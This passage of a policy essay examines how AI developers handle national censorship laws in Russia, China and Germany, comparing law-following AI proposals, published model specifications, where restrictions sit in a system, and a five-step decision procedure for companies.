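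Same-sex relationships have been legal in Russia since 1993, but it is illegal to speak favourably about them. A 2013 law banned "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations" among minors, and a December 2022 amendment extended the ban to all ages, with fines of up to 5 million roubles for organisations. The 2013 law covered the suggestion that traditional and non-traditional relationships are socially equal, which an honest answer to the 20-year-old would more or less convey. In November 2023 the Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist. People can be imprisoned for taking part in it, but no organisation of that name exists, so nobody can be sure who belongs to it.

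No published Chinese statute mentions the events of 1989. The restriction on discussing them rests on broad clauses, such as the ban in the 2023 measures on content that damages social stability or the country's image, and on unpublished instructions to media and internet companies. The penalties can still be severe. In 2019 a court in Chengdu convicted four men over a liquor label that punned on the date of the killings, and sent one to prison for three and a half years.

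### Law as an alignment target

One proposal is to train AI systems to obey the law much as people must. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter set out the best-known version in a 2025 article on law-following AI. They were worried that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, might do anything their owners wanted. They want developers to build agents that refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the person or company the agent works for (*The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025). They base this on agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. An employee who commits fraud on the boss's orders is still liable, because working for someone doesn't remove the duty to obey the law.

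O'Keefe and his co-authors limited their claim to high-stakes settings such as government, and to a broad set of laws that includes the core of constitutional and criminal law. An agent built this way would refuse to fake evidence against an opposition leader. Their proposal is a poorer guide for a chatbot asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. A censorship rule hardly seems to belong to the core of criminal law, but a Russian prosecutor could reply that extremism is a serious crime in Russia.

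*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field of legal alignment, which it defines as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. A developer could have a model follow the rules that would apply to a human in its place, whether or not the law binds software. The developer could also use lawyers' methods of interpretation, which might help with a clause like the Russian one on traditions, since courts have long experience of applying broad phrases to particular cases. Or the developer could copy legal structures, such as a trustee's duty of loyalty.

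Kolt and colleagues prefer law to a company's own rules mainly because they see law as more legitimate. Companies choose most of their models' values with little public scrutiny. Democratic legislatures debate laws in the open, and courts test those laws in real disputes and give reasons for their decisions. But Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" rather than a complete answer, because plenty of harmful conduct is lawful.

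This argument also determines how far they can defend unjust law. They say law gets its authority from legitimate processes, "at least in democratic societies governed by the rule of law", and that one aim of legal alignment is to prevent abuse of power. So their case gives a developer no reason to obey an unpublished Chinese instruction about 1989, which nobody debated and no court will review. It gives a good reason to obey Section 130, which Germans can campaign to repeal. Russia's propaganda law is harder to place because a parliament passed it in public, but its opponents can't organise safely.

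The German jurist Gustav Radbruch proposed a more general rule in 1946, after the Nazi period. He argued that people should follow enacted law even when it is unjust, unless its conflict with justice becomes intolerable. German courts drew on this formula in the 1990s to convict East German border guards who had shot people trying to escape, although East German law had appeared to permit the shootings. A model trained to follow Radbruch's rule would obey many unjust laws but refuse to help with the shootings. It is much less clear whether withholding a history lesson is intolerable, and the formula doesn't settle that question.

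Another objection to using law as a target is that a model may enforce bad laws more consistently than people do. A teacher in Kazan may quietly answer a pupil's question despite the propaganda ban, and a police officer may choose to overlook it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's remark that machines that operate properly are "embodiments of law". A model that applied the ban in every conversation would remove the informal leniency that makes such a law bearable while people work to change it.

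It is also hard to say which country's law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including the places where the system operates, where its servers are, and where the developer, the user and anyone affected are. Suppose the man in Kazan reaches an American company's servers in Ireland through a connection that makes him appear to be in Amsterdam. Four countries then have some claim, but only one of them has the propaganda law. Kolt and colleagues suggest that models could use location data, contracts and regularly updated databases of each country's law, and that developers should test whether models identify the right jurisdiction. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which law applies.

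Finally, somebody has to decide which governments are legitimate enough to obey. OpenAI opposes leaving such decisions to the model. It argues that training models to choose which instructions to follow based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society would mean the company was ruling on morality at a very broad level. This is a fair warning, but obeying every local law is also a moral choice, and it favours whoever controls the legislature.

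### What developers have promised

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October 2026 that the company had reorganised its public rules for its models around five values. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the new version adds guidance on following social norms and supporting people's own choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the company's "red-line principles" had not changed from the previous version. However, the description of the highest level of rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of applicable laws, which he thinks is a bad change.

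The detailed policy on local law, which is older, is in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). A model in a local deployment should follow local law as long as this is consistent with the red lines. If the law requires the model to leave something out, it must state in each answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It must also identify anything it adds because of the law. The man in Kazan would therefore learn that the model had left out part of his answer because of Russian law, and he would at least know to look elsewhere.

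OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), the company's policy on versions for particular countries, repeats these rules. It divides the company's commitments into two groups:

| Where the commitment applies | What OpenAI commits to |
|---|---|
| Every deployment, including versions made with governments | No help with persecution or mass surveillance; no use for manipulation or for eroding participation in civic life; protection of privacy |
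| OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT | The above, plus access to safety-critical information, notice of omissions and additions, and no change to the substance or balance of facts |

The division matters because a government may want a version that OpenAI doesn't sell directly to consumers. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, citing the news outlet Semafor, reports that OpenAI was working on such a version for the United Arab Emirates with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. It would use the local dialect and restrict content to fit Emirati law and values. According to one person involved, a key goal was to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". OpenAI also planned to keep offering the standard ChatGPT there and show a notice whenever Emirati law blocked an answer.

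If that account is right, the Emirati version would be hard to reconcile with the rule that localisation can't alter the balance of facts. That rule might not apply if G42 offered the product, but the red line against eroding participation in civic processes still would, and a model that followed a monarchy's political line could well cross it. Explaining the monarchy's position when a user asked about it would be harmless, but arguing for it unprompted would not be. The pilot that OpenAI describes in Estonia, a version of ChatGPT for students that follows the national curriculum, raises much smaller problems.

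The policy leaves a tension even in OpenAI's own products, because an account of modern China that omits the killings of 1989 has a different balance of facts, despite any attached notice. The 2025 Model Spec handles this with an exception for legal compliance. Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, so the rules are better evidence of what the company intends than of what a user will see.

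Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgment. It has the model weigh the rule of law and legitimate authority against other values, including people's access to information. It also treats conscience as a backstop in case the law permits something terrible or changes for the worse. An earlier version borrowed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, but Kolt and colleagues note that the revised one does not. This gives the model more room to resist an unjust law, but it also makes the answer in Kazan harder to predict. Anthropic has mostly avoided the problem by not offering Claude in Russia or China, and OpenAI doesn't list either country as supported.

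The Chinese company DeepSeek's terms of use from January 2025 put disputes under the law of mainland China, even for users abroad, and contain nothing like OpenAI's promise to flag omissions. But DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and sell them. A student in Toronto who uses the app therefore agrees to Chinese law, while a Toronto company that runs the weights on its own computers does not. The licence does not, however, remove anything DeepSeek trained into the model.

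### Restrictions that stop at a border

A provider can confine a restriction to one country by putting it in the serving layer. It estimates a user's location from their internet address, phone number or billing details, then adds a filter or a set of instructions for that country only. If Russia repealed its propaganda law, the provider could remove the filter the same day. The method makes mistakes for some users, such as a German tourist in Moscow who gets the answers meant for Russians, or a Russian who gets the answers meant for Dutch users because a VPN makes them appear to be in the Netherlands.

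Restrictions in the weights, by contrast, "accompany every downstream copy", as Liu and colleagues put it. Their experiments could not show which layer produced the refusals they measured, but the extra refusals about China also appeared in models with openly available weights. They also point out that outsiders can find and count posts that a censor has deleted, whereas only the user who asked sees a refusal. A company abroad might therefore use such a model for months before anyone noticed the restrictions.

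Further training can remove a restriction from a model's weights, with some effort. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained on roughly 40,000 prompts to answer questions about some 300 subjects that China censors. Side effects of the restrictions may be harder to find. The security company CrowdStrike reported later that year that the original R1 weights were up to 50% more likely to produce code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned a subject sensitive in China, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike could not establish the cause, and R1 is now an old model. If political training was responsible, China's rules on speech also made software less safe in other countries.

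A company can also train a separate copy of the model for each country, as OpenAI reportedly planned to do for the Emirates. The restriction is then in the weights of that copy only. But the company has to repeat the work with every new model, and if somebody later sold or published the copy, its political line could spread abroad.

Russia's plans to export AI show why a foreign buyer should ask where the restrictions are. According to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*, Russia's AI law makes promoting AI abroad one of its aims and confirms that state-supported developers may export. In June 2026 Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior executive at Sberbank, told Reuters that the bank hoped to sell mainly to African, Asian, Latin American and Pacific countries that want their own AI but lack the money to develop it. He admitted that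 the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, but said they would be cheaper and buyers could adapt them.

The Atlantic Council points out that the law doesn't settle what a buyer would control. Suppose a government in West Africa wants GigaChat for its schools. If it rents a service that runs in Moscow, a pupil's question about the killings in Bucha would pass through filters that Sberbank built with Russian law in mind, and the Russian state might be able to obtain the pupil's data. If the government receives the weights and runs the model in its own country, those filters stay in Russia. Iva's small experiment suggests that the model would then answer most sensitive questions about Russia. A model built on Qwen might reproduce Chinese positions under either arrangement.

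Russia's rules favour the rented service because sovereign and national models must run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. A copy in West Africa would presumably not qualify. Buying the weights wouldn't guarantee uncensored answers either, since the buyer could add filters against its own opposition. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank and hardly a neutral observer of Russian exports, acknowledges that the repression might come from the buyer rather than Moscow.

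Russia also promotes the ethics code itself abroad, which Anna Ryzhova calls "ethical norm entrepreneurship". Meduza reports that Moscow does this at BRICS, the group of large non-Western economies, and at other international forums, while Russian civil society has no part in the process. The code's current English edition requires compliance with national legislation in general, so a signatory in another country would defer to its own government rather than Russia's. This makes the code attractive to many kinds of government, but it gives users nothing to appeal to when the national law is the problem.

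American companies also connect exports with political values. In a paper on security, OpenAI lists a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" among its principles. A buyer who wants independence should ask an American supplier the same questions about weights, filters, data and the right to switch the service off.

### A decision procedure

The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, tell companies to obey applicable law and respect human rights wherever they operate. Where the two conflict, companies should look for ways to honour the principles behind those rights. The Guiding Principles leave the method open. A company could work through these five questions each time a government wants its model to behave differently:

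1. Is the rule a law or an official's preference? The company should request a written order that names the legal basis, and decline if there is none. In February 2024 a junior Indian minister complained on social media about what Google's Gemini had written about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue. No court had ruled on the answer. The cost of insisting on an order is that an annoyed official can delay a licence or start a tax inspection.
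2. Does the rule restrict speech or require active harm? Leaving out a paragraph is a restriction. Identifying the person who asked is active harm, and the company should refuse. In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison for sending abroad official instructions on covering the anniversary of the 1989 killings, and Yahoo had supplied information about his email account. Making a model state a falsehood is nearer to active harm than to silence, because the user leaves with a wrong belief and no reason to check it. The cost of refusing can fall on local employees, whom the police can arrest.
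3. Can the company confine and disclose the restriction? It should apply only in that country, cover only what the law covers, and come with a notice. Google's Chinese search page did this from 2006, telling users when it had removed results. The costs are legal work in every country, mistakes about where users are, and governments that dislike the notice more than the missing answer.
4. Does compliance breach a human-rights floor? If the rule has no clear legal basis or fails the proportionality test, the company needs a strong reason to apply it even with a notice. The cost is that private employees end up judging a foreign parliament, and they may be ignorant of the country or biased against it.
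5. Would leaving be better for users? The company should compare its restricted product with whatever people would use instead. It can also stay available without complying and let the state block it, as Wikipedia has done in China. Leaving costs users the harmless help along with the forbidden answers, while staying gives the censor a respectable partner and tells other governments that the company will negotiate.

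The order saves work, because a demand with no legal basis or one that involves active harm never reaches the harder questions. The three requests give these results:

| Question | 1989, in China | Same-sex relationships, in Russia | Holocaust denial, in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law or preference? | Broad clauses and unpublished instructions | Published law with vague limits | Published law that independent courts apply |
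| Speech or active harm? | Speech, unless the state wants a false account or the student's name | Speech, unless the state wants the man's name or a claim that he is ill | Speech |
| Confine and disclose? | Confining is possible; the authorities are unlikely to accept a notice | Confining is possible; a notice may anger the regulator | Both are possible |
| Breach of the floor? | Yes | Yes | Human rights bodies disagree |
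| Leave? | Probably, for a foreign company | A foreign company can answer from abroad | No |

In Dresden, the model should decline to write the leaflet and offer the history instead. The German law changes little for most large developers, because their own rules already prohibit such material. OpenAI's Model Spec of 2025, for example, prohibits hateful content about religious and ethnic groups in every country. The law would matter more to a company that had promised its users unrestricted speech. That company could confine the refusal to Germany and explain it.

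The case against compliance is strong in Kazan. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2017 that Russia's propaganda law violated freedom of expression and discriminated against gay people. Russia has since left that court's jurisdiction, but it remains a party to the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights. A foreign company without staff in Russia risks little more than having its service blocked, so its model should answer honestly that a gay relationship can be happy and explain the legal risks of discussing it publicly. It should also keep as little data about the user as possible.

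Yandex can't do the same, because its employees live under the law. The best it could realistically do is say openly that it can't discuss the subject, provide health information, and tell the man that the relationship itself is legal. Some people will think Yandex should withdraw the product rather than take part. Keeping it available seems better, because without it the man would lose a useful assistant and gain nothing, since its replacement would face the same law. This holds only as long as the model never tells him that something is wrong with him. If the state began to require that, Yandex would be harming its users directly.

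The student in Chengdu is the hardest case for a company deciding whether to stay. A foreign company could offer a model that helps with medicine, engineering and English but declines to discuss 1989, with a notice that it is declining. This could be better for the student than a domestic model that deflects. But the authorities would have to tolerate the notice, and the 2023 measures give them ample grounds to forbid it. Without the notice, the company would be helping to hide the event, and staying out would be more defensible. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010 and moved the service to Hong Kong, which left most people in mainland China with domestic search engines. It is still debatable whether Chinese users were better off afterwards.

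A Chinese developer does not have that option, but it can build the restriction into its public service in China and keep it out of the weights it publishes, so that the student in Toronto gets a full answer. This takes extra work, and a regulator might object, but the 2023 measures do not require a company to censor answers for users in Canada.

This procedure can reasonably respect Germany's taboo and override China's, though a Chinese official could complain about the difference. The student wants to know something true, while the man in Dresden wants help spreading something false. German historians can also publish whatever they find about the Holocaust, and German citizens can argue in public that Section 130 should be repealed, but nobody in Chengdu can safely do the equivalent.

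The complaint has some basis, though. The European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly declined to protect Holocaust denial, but in 2011 the UN Human Rights Committee said that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with freedom of expression. Someone who agrees with the Committee could accept the results for Chengdu and Kazan and still think a company should comply with Section 130 only in Germany, under protest and with a notice.
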